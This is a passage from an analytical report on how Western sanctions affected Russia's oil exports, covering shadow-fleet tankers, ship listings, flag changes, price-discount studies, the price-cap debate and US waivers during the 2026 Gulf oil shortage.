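Russia kept its export volumes up throughout the switch. Its seaborne crude exports rose from 3.1 million barrels a day in 2021 to 3.5 million in 2023, whereas the exports of earlier targets of oil sanctions fell substantially.

When the EU and the United States tightened sanctions on Iran in 2012, Iran's oil exports roughly halved from about 2.5 million barrels a day. Evasion did not restore them, and they stayed low until the nuclear agreement lifted the sanctions in January 2016. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, exports fell even lower, to 434,000 barrels a day in 2020. They recovered to about 1.6 million in 2024 and 2025, mostly on shadow tankers, according to S&P Global. That is still about a third below their level before the sanctions returned. The pandemic deepened the fall in 2020. Much of the recovery came under the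 Biden administration, so looser enforcement could explain it just as well as Iran's experience with evasion could.

Venezuela's oil exports also roughly halved in the two years after the United States sanctioned its state oil company in January 2019. The industry was already collapsing, and exports later recovered partly because the United States allowed Chevron to resume exporting. The Venezuelan case therefore does not give a clean estimate of how quickly evasion restores trade.

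Iran took years to build an evasion network and Russia took months, which fits the idea that a second network forms faster than the first. But if earlier networks were the reason, we would expect Russia to have reused ships, brokers or buyers from them.

Russia reused few ships from the Iranian and Venezuelan oil trades. Hilgenstock and colleagues found only 12 tankers that had carried both Russian and Iranian oil since December 2022, and two that had carried both Russian and Venezuelan oil. Many of the ships in the Iranian trade are too large for Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports, and others have owners whom Russia cannot control. CREA adds that Russia struggled to hire ships from the Iranian trade and that many owners did not want to commit to Russia full-time.

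*Russia's Shadow Fleet* found that 33% of the tankers that had switched off their signals near Venezuelan ports in 2021 and 2022 were working with Russian crude by February 2023. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a ship that left Venezuela before December 2022 would not count as serving both countries after that date. A third of Venezuela's small fleet would also make up only a modest part of Russia's. Russia later drew more on Iran's fleet. Of 38 tankers it recruited between December 2023 and May 2024 to replace listed ones, nine had carried Iranian oil in 2023.

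There is better evidence that the networks shared corporate services. Hilgenstock and colleagues traced 72 tanker owners and managers to one address in the Marshall Islands. Of these, 46 had carried Russian oil without International Group insurance, and six tankers belonging to the other 26 had carried Iranian oil. *Winning the Race of the Red Queen* (2025), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours aggressive sanctions, argues that Russia and Iran also learn evasion methods from each other. That is plausible for methods such as transferring oil between ships at sea, but the time this saved is hard to measure.

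India became Russia's biggest new customer without having been part of an existing evasion network. It bought less than 100,000 barrels a day from Russia in 2021 and 1.78 million in 2023. Indian refiners could buy openly because the price cap did not bind them, while Iran's customers risked American secondary sanctions. Russia also started with its own state fleet and could keep using Western ships while it found others. These advantages are enough to explain why Russia's network formed faster than Iran's, so the comparison does not establish that second networks form faster in general.

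### What happened to ships after listing

The United States began listing tankers for breaches of the price cap in October 2023. By May 2024 it had listed 41, and all but three were idle. The tankers had cost an estimated $800 million to $900 million. Hilgenstock and colleagues contrast this with the listing of shipping companies, which transferred their tankers to other companies. Sun Ship Management, which had about 84 tankers in mid-2023, transferred many of them to another Emirati company. After sanctions in May 2024, some moved again, to a company registered in the building next door. Listing a ship is harder to escape than listing a company, because a ship keeps the same identification number when its name, flag or owner changes.

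Idling ships did not stop the oil shipments, however, because Russia recruited 38 replacements with nearly 90% of the carrying capacity of the 41 listed ships. At that rate of replacement, listing a few dozen tankers every half year makes evasion more expensive but cannot shrink the trade.

In January 2025 the United States listed 183 more vessels, and in May the EU and Britain added about 300 between them. Brookings grouped listed ships by which governments had named them, and compared how much oil they carried from February to May 2025 with the same months of 2024. The amount fell most for the 34 ships that the United States, the EU and Britain had all listed. It also fell noticeably for the other groups of ships listed by the United States, and for ships listed by the EU alone or by the EU and Britain. It changed little for ships listed only by Britain. Brookings cautions that this does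 not prove causation, since the governments may have chosen different kinds of ships.

Later data also suggest that American listings are more effective than others. Dodonov and colleagues report that 135 of the 621 tankers listed by at least one Western government loaded Russian oil in December 2025. Of those listed by the United States, only about 15% continued to load in Russia from August to December. The threat of secondary sanctions probably explains much of the difference.

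Large listings can also briefly increase the shadow fleet's share of the trade by scaring off operators they don't target. In May 2025, the month of the big European and British listings, the share of Russian crude on non-G7 tankers rose to 80.9% because Greek operators pulled back (Lin 2025). They returned in June.

By October 2026, tankers already under sanctions were carrying 60% of Russia's seaborne oil, according to CREA's *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026). Tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried another 37%, and unlisted shadow tankers carried the rest. These figures cover refined products as well as crude, which raises the Western share.

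The 60% figure covers only the oil that still moves, so it doesn't show that listings have no effect. If governments list all 600 ships in a fleet and 400 of them stop working, listed ships still carry 100% of the fleet's oil. The proportion of listed ships that keep working is a better test, and it was well under half in late 2025. Still, enough listed ships were working in October to carry most of Russia's oil, so being listed no longer excludes a tanker from the trade.

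American sanctions listings may also be becoming less effective. Petrenko, Kravtsev and colleagues found in *Share of Russian-Flagged Vessels in Shadow Fleet Shipments Nearly Quadruples* that 82 tankers exported Russian oil under the Russian flag in the first quarter of 2026. The United States had listed 60% of them, or about 49, though an American waiver covered some of the trade in March.

Listing tankers also leaves fewer ships to carry oil that is not under sanctions. In October 2026, with freight rates at a record high, Washington was considering letting listed tankers carry that oil, according to *UK Tightens Russian Oil Sanctions as U.S. Weighs Relief* (Schuler, 2026). Britain had by then listed more than 600 tankers and wanted its allies to tighten the rules.

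### Pressure on flag registries

Every ship at sea needs a flag, meaning registration in a country whose laws apply on board. Normally, only that country may stop the ship on the high seas. Many shipowners register in places such as Panama or Liberia, which charge little and require little information. Western governments have pressed these registries to expel sanctioned tankers, and the tankers have moved from one registry to the next.

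An early shift between flags followed the first American sanctions listings. Between January and February 2024, shadow shipments of crude fell from 560,000 to 270,000 barrels a day under Liberia's flag and stopped under the Marshall Islands' flag. In the same month, shadow shipments of refined products rose by 50% under Panama's flag and by 130% under Gabon's. By spring 2026, the leading flags were those of Cameroon, Russia and Sierra Leone, according to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026). Some ships had claimed to belong to registries that had never accepted them.

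False flags became risky as more countries detained the ships that used them. Wickenden counts 112 falsely flagged shadow vessels at the end of October 2025 and 40 a year later, when they carried 3% of the fleet's deliveries. Over the same year, the number of Russian-flagged shadow tankers making deliveries rose from 20 to 62, and their share of deliveries from 6% to 47%. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the change to a decline in the number of available flags after cooperative registries closed and detentions increased.

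Petrenko and colleagues reconstructed the histories of the 82 ships under the Russian flag in early 2026. Only 17 had flown it since before 2022. Eight had changed flag six times, eight more had done so seven times, and one had done so nine times. About 22% had used false flags, most often those of Gambia, Comoros and Benin. The number of false flags fell by 72 while the number of Russian-flagged tankers rose by 42, so not every falsely flagged ship can have switched to the Russian flag, but enough large tankers did to keep the oil flowing.

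This is displacement, but it has a disadvantage for Russia, which used to be able to deny responsibility for these ships and will now find that harder after a spill. Petrenko and colleagues could identify liability insurance for only 30 of the 81 Russian-flagged shadow tankers, all of it from Russian companies. However, the ships now have a government that will defend them, and RUSI reports that some have passed through the English Channel with military escorts. Pressure on the registries has therefore made the ships easier to identify but politically more dangerous to stop.

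### Boarding and seizure

The law of the sea allows a warship to board a vessel on the high seas if there is good reason to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. This makes a tanker with a false flag easier to board legally than one with a valid Russian registration. A government can also rely on its own sanctions law, but it has limited powers over a foreign ship only passing through its waters.

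The United States has gone furthest. Between December 2025 and mid-January 2026, it seized six tankers that it accused of carrying Venezuelan crude, according to S&P Global. One flew the Russian flag, and another had carried Russian crude until 2024. Any later change in Venezuela's exports is weak evidence of the seizures' effect, because American forces captured the country's president in early January and the US government then took a direct part in selling its oil.

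European governments have mostly stopped ships one at a time. In January 2026, German media reported that police had turned away a shadow tanker. Later that year, Royal Marines and British National Crime Agency officers boarded the sanctioned tanker *Smyrtos* in the English Channel. The boarding took six hours, and Royal Navy vessels then escorted the ship. Schuler reports that Britain held it to investigate alleged sanctions violations.

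Russia exports an Aframax cargo of crude about every five hours, so occasional boardings directly stop almost none of the oil. In October 2026, months after the *Smyrtos* operation, Wickenden found Russian crude exports up 6% on the previous month. To have a larger effect, boardings would have to deter shipowners, and arrest is a greater threat to them than a sanctions listing. An owner can still sell a listed ship or send it to Russia, but loses the use of an arrested ship at once and may lose the cargo too. Owners evidently took the risk of detention seriously enough to give up false flags. Most of the oil now travels under flags that give a navy less reason to board, and stopping it would mean confronting Russia directly.

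## Price studies of the oil sanctions

Ship tracking shows how Russia kept exporting oil, but not how much it earned. If a country exports as much as before but receives $30 less per barrel, the sanctions have still hurt it. Economists have therefore studied the discount on Russian oil to estimate the damage and work out which measure caused it.

### How a discount is measured

The "free on board" price of oil is its price at the port of loading, and the delivered price adds freight and insurance. *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap* (Kilian, Rapson and Schipper, 2024) compares the two for March 2023. Urals crude cost about $44 a barrel at Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports and about $62 delivered to India, while the North Sea benchmark was $78. The discount to the benchmark was therefore $34 at the Russian ports but only about $17 in India.

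*Assessing the impacts of oil sanctions on Russia* (Spiro, Wachtmeister and Gars, 2025) breaks down Russia's price in the same way. It subtracts the buyer's discount from the world price to get the delivered price, then subtracts transport costs to get the price Russia receives.

This arithmetic does not explain why buyers get a discount. It may reflect their bargaining power, but refiners and their banks may also want compensation for the risk of penalties. It is also unclear who receives the money attributed to transport costs. In early 2026, Urals sold for about $42 a barrel at the Baltic port of Primorsk, but its discount was just over $12 on arrival in India. According to gCaptain's *Russian Oil Most Discounted Since 2023 on Western Sanctions* (2026), it was unclear whether the difference between the port and delivered prices went to Russians. If shippers tied to Russian oil companies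 overcharge for freight, the discount at the port overstates Russia's loss.

The choice of benchmark usually matters less than the choice of price source. *Desperate for buyers, Russia throws India its biggest oil discounts yet* (Euromaidan Press) put the delivered discount in India in November 2025 at $7 against Brent, and *Russian Urals discount widens to $6/bbl* (Bharadwaj, 2025) put it at just over $6 against the Middle Eastern benchmark Oman/Dubai. For the same month, S&P Global put Urals at Primorsk at $49.49, a discount of $14.17, while KSE Institute (2025) put it at about $43.50, which would make the discount about $20.

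Such disagreements are likely when few traders disclose what they pay. While EU governments were still debating the level of the price cap, an American official warned that quotes of around $52 for Urals did not represent the wider market (Reuters, *U.S. urges caution on low-quoted Russian oil prices*, 2022).

### What Russian customs records revealed

*Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports* (Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2023) uses Russian customs records instead of quoted prices. The records give the invoiced value and volume of every crude oil transaction from January 2019 to December 2022. The paper divides value by volume to get a price per barrel and sorts the transactions by port and destination. The prices are comparable because the buyer paid for freight separately under nearly all the seaborne contracts.

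They found an average export price of about $74 in December 2022, when the quoted Urals price was $52. One reason for the difference is that Urals quotes leave out the much more expensive oil that Russia sells to China from the Pacific coast and by pipeline. Another is that companies agree on a price before they ship the oil, so customs prices lag the market by about a month. Because of this lag, the discount depends heavily on which month's Brent price is used for comparison. December's average export price was $7 below that month's Brent price but $17 below November's.

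In *Russian Oil Exports Under International Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2023), the same group extended the analysis to March 2023. The table combines prices from both studies. Its discounts are relative to the Brent price one month earlier, to allow for the delay.

| Route | Price, December 2022 | Discount | Price, 2023 Q1 | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic ports to India | $58 | $33 | $44 | $38 |
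| Black Sea ports to India | $58 | $33 | $44 | $38 |
| Black Sea ports to Turkey | $58 | $33 | $49 | $34 |
| Pacific ports to China | $84 | $7 | $73 | $9 |
| Pipelines to China | $81 | $10 | $70 | $12 |

The December figures cover only the weeks after the embargo and the cap took effect, but companies had probably agreed on many of those prices earlier. Most of the discount on western routes therefore seems to predate both measures. Babina and colleagues trace it to the spring of 2022, when European buyers began to withdraw and nobody was yet discussing a cap.

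Differences in discounts between ports also suggest that the loss of European customers mattered more than the cap. The cap applied to all seaborne crude, but the large discounts appeared only at ports that used to serve Europe. Crude from Russia's Pacific ports had always gone mainly to Asia, and its discount hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because Russia could more easily do without Western tankers on the short Pacific voyages.

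The data have other weaknesses. Invoices do not show when or whether the buyer paid, and some of the shipments that customs officers recorded as crude may have been refined products. Babina and colleagues also note that the Russian government had reasons to under-report prices. If it did, the true discounts were smaller than the recorded ones.

### Did the attestations work?

In the first quarter of 2023, practically all the crude at Russia's western ports sold for less than the $60 cap, so traders could honestly sign the price attestations. Kozmino, the main Pacific port, was a better test of the attestations because the average price there was $73.

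Hilgenstock and colleagues found that more than 95% of the crude from Kozmino sold for over $60 a barrel that quarter. Ship tracking indicated that about 51% of shipments from the port used a tanker with an owner or liability insurer in the G7 or EU. For most of these, the insurer was the only Western link.

The economists could not match each invoice to a ship, but much of the oil carried on Western-owned or Western-insured ships must have sold above the $60 cap. Their price records cover 61.7 million barrels, and their shipping records cover 73 million, of which about 37 million travelled on such ships. Even if all the oil missing from the price records had sold for less than $60, at least 23 million of those 37 million barrels would have sold above the cap. Some of the insurance records may have been out of date, which would lower this figure, but only a great many errors would bring it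 close to zero.

The paperwork did not keep Western firms out of the trade at the one major port where the cap was well below the market price. The buyers were mostly trading companies in the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong, which would have had to supply the attestations. We cannot tell from these records whether the insurers believed them. Hilgenstock and colleagues recommended that authorities audit the riskiest routes, because firms had to produce supporting documents only if an authority asked.

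False attestations may mainly have given Russia time to adapt. Kilian and colleagues cite an estimate that only 12% of Kozmino's crude had Western insurance by June 2023. They take this as a sign that the cap hardly mattered there in March either, but that conflicts with the 51% found for the first quarter. It seems more likely that the port relied on Western services at first and replaced them as other tankers became available.

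Evidence for later years is thinner. FREE Policy Briefs' *The Case for a Transport Ban on Russian Oil* estimates that about 35% of shipments in October 2025 were officially compliant and that false paperwork probably covered a large part of them. The claim about paperwork is a judgement rather than a measurement. It is plausible because KSE Institute's figures imply that Urals sold for almost $52 at Primorsk that month, above the EU's cap of $47.60 but below the American cap of $60.

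The amount a price cap would have cost Russia depended heavily on compliance. Babina and colleagues calculated the effect of a $60 cap starting in March 2022, when oil was expensive. By the end of that year, Russia would have lost about $24 billion if all shipments to countries outside the coalition, except pipeline oil to China, had complied, and about $10 billion if none had.

### Freight, bargaining power and the price cap

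Kilian and colleagues tried to explain why the discount on Urals grew between January 2022, before the invasion, and March 2023. In January 2022, Urals cost about $2 more delivered to Rotterdam than at the Russian port. By March 2023, the discount at the port had reached $34, an increase of $32. Delivery costs rose by $15, from $2 for Rotterdam to $17 for India. They attribute the remaining $17 of the increase to India's bargaining power as the only large buyer left for Urals.

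To check this, they built a model of the world oil market that leaves out the price cap. A parameter for each buyer's power equals 1 in a competitive market and 0.5 if a single buyer fully exploits its position. The model reproduces the prices of March 2023 when the parameter is 0.87 for India and 0.83 for China, so the discounts can be explained without either country having much power. It attributes $16 of the fall in the Urals price to transport, $19 to bargaining power, and $8 to changes in the world market unrelated to sanctions.

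The model does not establish that bargaining power was the cause. Kilian and colleagues chose the parameter so that the model would match the observed prices, so the parameter would also include any discount that buyers demanded for legal risk. They offer some separate evidence from Indian import prices. Delivered Urals cost India $3 more than other crude from 2018 to early 2022, then $6 less for the rest of 2022. This $9 change is about half of what they need to explain. They argue that India's bargaining power probably grew further once the formal embargo began.

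They conclude that the cap had a negligible effect on price, given that Western firms could still carry the oil. They argue that the cap should not have lowered the price in early 2023, because Urals already sold for far less than $60. When Urals later rose above $60, Russia sold it at the higher price anyway. They credit the cap with getting the EU to drop its planned ban on shipping services, which might have caused a price spike, and with getting Russia to spend money on tankers.

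Wolfram (2024), in *Understanding the Price Cap on Russian Oil*, rejects this conclusion. She argues that the cap, which she helped design, can lower Russia's price even when Urals crude trades below $60 a barrel, because insurers and shipowners cannot see the price and fear penalties if a cargo turns out to have sold above the cap. They charge extra for that risk, and Russia bears the cost. She cites a news report that put this premium at $7 to $9 a barrel in April 2024.

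She also argues that bargaining power cannot explain why the discount has varied so much since the embargo began, and she proposes a test using refined products. China and India are net exporters of these products, so they should have little bargaining power over Russian supplies of them. If the discounts on Russian products grew anyway, something else must have caused the increase. The limited evidence Wolfram had seen, based on Russian tax receipts, suggested that the discounts did grow after the price cap on products began in early 2023.

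In their *Response to “Understanding the Price Cap on Russian Oil”*, Kilian, Rapson and Schipper point out that the $7 to $9 in the news report was the whole cost of freight and insurance, which leaves her without a figure for the risk premium. They attribute the changes in the discount to cheaper freight and to the growth of the shadow fleet, which made Russia less dependent on Indian and Chinese buyers.

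They also argue that a risk premium makes no sense, because insurers face no risk if they can verify the price, and governments cannot enforce the cap if nobody can verify it. This argument is weak because an insurer that cannot check a price today may still fear that investigators will check it later. They do not address her test with refined products either, since their study covers only crude.

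The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kilian and colleagues compare the cap with an embargo that leaves Western shipping freely available, and Wolfram objects that no government was considering such a policy. Their remaining dispute is over the size of the premium for legal risk, which neither side has measured. The United States stepped up enforcement in October 2023, and the discount rose from $13 that September to $17 the following February. Kilian and colleagues consider this a minor change, whereas Wolfram takes it as a sign that enforcement works.

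### Banks, ships and oil companies

That $4 rise is also the only price evidence for the effect of threatening foreign banks. In December 2023 the United States announced that it could cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled transactions for Russia's military industry. The threat did not target oil payments, but a bank that cannot tell how a Russian client uses its money may refuse more business than it has to. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned the oil producers Gazprom Neft and Surgutneftegaz, along with more than 180 ships. In October 2025 it sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, the two largest producers, and gave their customers until 21 November to stop dealing with them or risk secondary sanctions.

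| Measure | Discount at Russian ports | Volume | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to foreign banks, December 2023 | Rose from $13 to $17 between September and February, with other measures | No separate estimate | Unknown |
| Two producers and over 180 ships, January 2025 | Rose above $15 | Seaborne crude exports little changed | Probably under 12 weeks |
| Rosneft and Lukoil, October 2025 | Rose from $12–13 to almost $26 by early December | Shipments to India fell by 57% in November, but total exports held up | About 19 weeks |

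The January 2025 estimate is rough. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia selling oil at year's record discounts* (2025) reports that the discount passed $15 after those sanctions and did not reach that level again until November. By the second quarter it had fallen to close to 15% of Brent, or about $10, according to Russian central bank figures quoted in Reuters' *Russia’s Urals oil price discount widens to 23% in November* (2025). The United States listed the producers and the ships on the same day, so prices cannot show which of the two mattered more.

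The October sanctions had a larger effect. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's flagship oil price drops as buyers retreat ahead of US sanctions* reports that India's five largest refineries, which together bought about 1 million barrels a day from Russia, refused cargoes due after the deadline. Chinese state companies stopped buying directly from Rosneft and Lukoil. S&P Global found that Russian shipments to China fell by 25% in November and those to Turkey by 43%.

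The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Russia's oil exports rose from 3.9 to 4.2 million barrels a day in the first week of December, while an extra 20 million barrels, or about five days of exports, sat in tankers at sea. Much of the apparent drop in trade was therefore oil that had been shipped but not yet sold.

New sellers also took over from the sanctioned ones. By December, Rosneft and Lukoil accounted for only 19% of Russia's crude exports and newly emerged traders for 29%, according to KSE Institute (2026). Changing the sellers named on invoices took about ten weeks, but the delivered discount in India still rose from $3 before the sanctions to $7 in November and more than $12 in early 2026.

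This episode bears on the argument between Wolfram and her critics. The discount roughly doubled between September and October, although the voyage to India had not become any longer. Even the Pacific grade, ESPO, which had largely escaped the embargo's effects, lost $5.50 a barrel in November. Fear of American penalties can evidently cost Russia a lot. But it works partly by driving buyers away, which strengthens the bargaining position of those who remain, so the effects of fear and bargaining power are hard to separate even in principle.

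The estimated effect depends on whose prices we use. S&P Global's assessments show the average discount at Primorsk rising by less than $2 between October and November. The central bank's figures show it rising from 17% to 23% of Brent, which is closer to S&P Global's estimate than to the $23.50 discount reported in mid-November. All the sources show the discount rising, but only one set of prices supports the claim that the sanctions doubled it.

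*Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed* (2026) tests how Urals' discount to Brent moved around major announcements up to January 2026. The outbreak of the war is associated with a cumulative widening of about $22, but none of the later sanctions announcements produced a significant reaction. Tests of this kind work best when the market reacts at once. After the October announcement, the discount was still only $13 to $14 at the start of November and widened sharply as the deadline approached, so a test covering a short period around the announcement would miss most of the change.

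Prices also cannot separate the effect of the American sanctions from that of other events that autumn. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, points out that the EU and Britain introduced their own restrictions in the same month. The United States had also doubled its tariffs on Indian goods to 50% over India's purchases of Russian oil, and it removed the extra tariff early in 2026. The data company Kpler, which Bharadwaj cites, attributed the wider discount partly to weak demand. The timing of the refineries' refusals strongly suggests that the threat of American penalties mattered most, but no study has quantified its share.

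We also do not know how long the discount would have lasted. OSW dates the first signs of erosion to early March 2026, when the discount fell by $5 in a week because other oil had suddenly become scarce.

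## The 2026 oil shortage as a test

The 2026 oil shortage is the closest thing to an experiment on demand pressure, because it came from a war that had nothing to do with Russian oil, and the sanctions on Russia and Iran remained law. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait. Most tankers stopped sailing, and Gulf producers cut output as their storage filled up. Refiners across Asia suddenly wanted sanctioned oil that many of them had avoided.

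Brent had already climbed from $61 a barrel at New Year to $72 as fears of a conflict grew, according to *Crude oil and petroleum product prices increased sharply* (2026) by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Brent passed $100 on 12 March and ended the month at $118. Vigil, a former US Treasury sanctions adviser who is critical of the government's response, puts the peak at over $120 in *Trump Gambled by Easing Oil Sanctions on Iran and Russia*.

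### Three days to the first waiver

The attack came on a Saturday, when oil markets are closed. Brent rose from $71.32 on the Friday before to $77.24 on Monday 2 March, according to Politis' *Tracking Oil Prices Since the Beginning of the War 100 Days Ago*. The US Treasury issued its first waiver on Thursday 5 March, three days after the price jumped and five days after the strait closed. The next morning Brent was at about $84, only 18% above its pre-war price. Russia had needed ten months to move most of its crude to shadow tankers, so the US government loosened its rule far faster than the evasion network had grown.

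That first waiver gave Indian refiners 30 days to buy Russian oil that was already on ships. S&P Global (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the oil as "already stranded at sea". A week later, on the day Brent passed $100, the Treasury opened the same kind of trade to buyers in most countries. Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's sanctions blog, notes that this general waiver expressly included oil from sanctioned producers and oil on sanctioned ships. It also allowed firms to insure, crew, repair and register those ships for the voyage. The waiver did not mention the price cap, and in Vigil's view this omission effectively suspended the cap for Americans who dealt in these cargoes.

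On 20 March the Treasury issued a similar waiver for Iranian oil, although the United States was at war with Iran. The waiver put no limits on payment, whereas under the sanctions relief that ended in 2018, buyers had paid into escrow accounts and Iran could use the money only for humanitarian trade.

The Treasury renewed the Russian waiver in April and again on 18 May, two days after it had lapsed. Countries short of energy were lobbying Washington for access to Russian crude, according to gCaptain, and Bessent said the May renewal would help "the most vulnerable nations". But that renewal covered only oil loaded by 17 April. A tanker takes about 38 days from the Baltic to India, so the renewal mostly helped ships already well on their way.

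By mid-June tankers were passing through the strait again. President Trump said he could soon reimpose the sanctions "because the oil is now flowing", and the waiver lapsed on 17 June, as The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026) reported.

Five days later the Treasury loosened the sanctions on Iran much further. *Trump Treasury Issues Sweeping Iran Oil Waiver* (Schuler, 2026) describes a licence for the production, sale and shipment of Iranian oil, whereas the March waiver had covered only cargoes at sea. *U.S. eases Iran oil sanctions under temporary peace agreement* (World Oil, 2026) reports that the licence was to run for 60 days, until 21 August, under a temporary peace agreement. The peace ended before then, and in mid-July the US Navy resumed a blockade of Iranian ports.

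### The autumn decisions

Prices then rose for three months. Brent averaged $124 in October, according to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), even though the Gulf's lost production had shrunk from 10.9 million barrels a day in May to 2.5 million. The world had run down its oil stocks, and attacks on tankers in the Middle East and the Black Sea had made shipping scarce.

Congress had meanwhile passed a new sanctions law, which Trump signed on 18 September. It provides for sanctions on Russian officials, banks and tankers, and for tariffs of up to 100% on goods from the five largest importers of Russian oil or gas, according to Xinhua's *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill into law* (2026). The sponsors originally wanted tariffs of 500%. Meduza's *Trump signs Washington's long-awaited 'sanctions from hell' law against Russia* (2026) reports that the president had 30 days to impose most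 of the measures but could suspend them.

But before the 30 days were up, the government made three decisions that granted or extended sanctions relief. On 9 October, after a call between Trump and Vladimir Putin, it suspended its sanctions on Russian diesel for six months. *General License No. 135* (2026), issued by the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), has no loading deadline and lets Americans import the fuel. Euronews' *US extends sanctions waiver for Russian oil giant Lukoil until 2027* (2026) reported that the Treasury extended a waiver for the oil company on 15 October. The Treasury also separately licensed some dealings with Lukoil's Bulgarian companies. On 16 October, Trump waived the new law's main sanctions and tariffs two days before they were due to start, according to ABC News' *Trump signs order waiving Graham Act sanctions on Russia* (2026).

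| Date in 2026 | American decision | Approximate price of Brent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Waiver for Russian oil at sea, India only | $84 |
| 12 March | Waiver for Russian oil at sea, most buyers | $100 |
| 20 March | Waiver for Iranian oil at sea | $112 |
| Mid-April | Renewal of the Russian waiver | $90–100 |
| 18 May | Second renewal of the Russian waiver | $112 |
| 17 June | Russian waiver lapses | $80 |
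| 22 June | Waiver for Iranian production and sales | $80 |
| 9–16 October | Diesel licence, Lukoil extension, waiver of the new law | $124 (monthly average) |

The diesel licence released little fuel at first, because American sanctions were not the main obstacle. Trump said Russia would supply up to 4.8 million tonnes, but a Russian ban on diesel exports had been in force since 8 July, as Ship & Bunker's *US Lifts Sanctions on Russian Diesel for Six Months After Trump-Putin Call* pointed out. Russia later extended the ban to the end of January, with quotas for selected companies. Drone attacks had also kept the port of Tuapse from loading any oil products since August. Wickenden found that diesel loadings at Russian ports tripled in October, but no Russian diesel reached an American port that month.

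### Prices, buyers and revenue

Before the war, Russia was losing customers. S&P Global recorded Russian oil deliveries to India of 503,000 barrels a day in February, 43% less than in January, although some ships with no known destination may have ended up there. After the waivers, Indian refiners agreed to buy about 60 million barrels of Russian oil, or four months of imports at February's rate. They paid $5 to $15 a barrel more than Brent, according to Vigil.

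Earlier in the year, the same refiners had paid about $12 a barrel less than Brent. Brent averaged $103 in March, $32 more than in February, according to EIA figures in Rigzone's *EIA Boosts 2026 Brent Oil Price Projection to $96*. On these numbers, the price of a barrel of Russian crude delivered to India rose from about $59 to between $108 and $118. More than half of that increase came from the rise in Brent, and the rest from the discount turning into a premium.

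New customers also appeared, including the Philippines and South Korea, both American allies. By October South Korea was the fifth-largest buyer of Russian fossil fuels, with purchases of €488 million. But according to Wickenden's figures, 54% of this was liquefied natural gas, which the oil waivers did not cover.

Vigil cites a *Financial Times* estimate that Russia may have earned an extra $150 million a day from oil in March. Much of that would have come without any waiver. Russia was exporting about 3.4 million barrels of crude a day by sea, so a $32 rise in Brent was worth about $109 million a day even if the discount on Russian crude stayed the same. The waivers added at most roughly the remaining $41 million a day, since the shortage would have narrowed the discount anyway. This calculation ignores refined products and the delay between agreeing a price and delivering the oil, so it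 gives only an order of magnitude.

October is better evidence that Russia could profit without a licence. Russia's seaborne crude earned €352 million a day that month, 23% more than in September and the most in Wickenden's data, which begin in January 2022. China and India both spent record amounts on Russian fossil fuels. The general waiver had lapsed in June and the new licence covered only diesel, so American sanctions on crude formally applied, and high prices were apparently enough to produce record revenue despite them. Refiners may also have judged from Trump's friendlier tone towards Russia that he would not penalise them, in which case the sanctions were weaker in practice than on paper.

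A tougher price cap would have recovered only part of this money. Wickenden estimates that a fully enforced cap of $30 on crude, with lower caps on products, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by 25% in October. With Brent at $124, a cap that reached every barrel would have cut that revenue by far more. The estimate is presumably low because most of the oil travelled on shadow tankers.

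### What the November discounts mean

In early November, as more Gulf oil reached the market, Russia's discounts widened again. Sellers offered Urals for $31 a barrel less than Brent at the Baltic ports and $33 less at Novorossiysk on the Black Sea. The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026), citing the price-reporting agency Argus, calls these the widest discounts since April 2023. But Russian crude for December delivery to India's west coast cost $94.38, only $2.25 less than Brent.

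The gap between the Baltic and Indian discounts, about $29 a barrel, covers transport and any profit for carriers and traders, some of whom may have Russian links. For an Aframax tanker carrying 700,000 barrels, that is $20 million, or roughly $265,000 a day over a 76-day round trip, before fuel and insurance. In March 2023 the gap was $17 a barrel. The comparison is approximate because the two November quotes are for different delivery dates and Brent was falling quickly that week.

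If Indian refiners had feared penalties or had great bargaining power, they would have demanded a discount much larger than $2.25. Shipping costs therefore account for most of the discount at the ports. Argus attributed that discount to shipping costs and weak demand. EIA reports that the tanker attacks had pushed up rates for the whole market, so tankers carrying unrestricted oil cost more too. An analyst who looked only at port prices would conclude that the sanctions were hurting Russia more than at any time since early 2023, even though much of the change came from freight.

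The delivered price is the better guide to what buyers were willing to pay, and it responded to the extra supply. In November, India imported 2.1 million barrels a day through the Strait of Hormuz, more than the 1.8 million it bought from Russia. The delivered discount returned for the first time since August, though it was still far below the $12 of early 2026. Russia lost some pricing power but kept its customers, as export volumes from the Baltic and Novorossiysk hardly changed.

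### Relief for importers or a gift to sellers

In March, Bessent argued that the waivers would add supply. He counted about 130 million barrels of Russian oil and 140 million of Iranian oil at sea, and said some 260 million "excess barrels" could steady the market for about three weeks.

Most of these barrels were probably not surplus. S&P Global counted 120 million barrels of Russian crude at sea on 4 March, equal to about 35 days of exports. A single voyage from the Baltic to India takes about that long, and much of the oil was on its way to a buyer. Vigil also says that most of the Iranian oil was already in transit.

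By June Bessent was defending the waivers differently. Space War's *Treasury chief says US may issue country-specific sanction waivers for oil*, an AFP report, quotes him telling Congress that Russia had gained "very little incremental revenue" because its oil had always been going to China and could now go to American allies. This is plausible, but it undermines what he said in March, because if China would have bought the oil anyway, the waivers added almost nothing to world supply. Any supply they did add was oil that Russia could not otherwise have sold.

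The best argument for the waivers is that they let oil reach buyers who urgently needed it. A refinery in the Philippines that depended on the Gulf could not wait for the strait to reopen, and without a waiver it risked American penalties for buying the cargoes that were available. Paying more than the Brent price may still have been better than shutting down.

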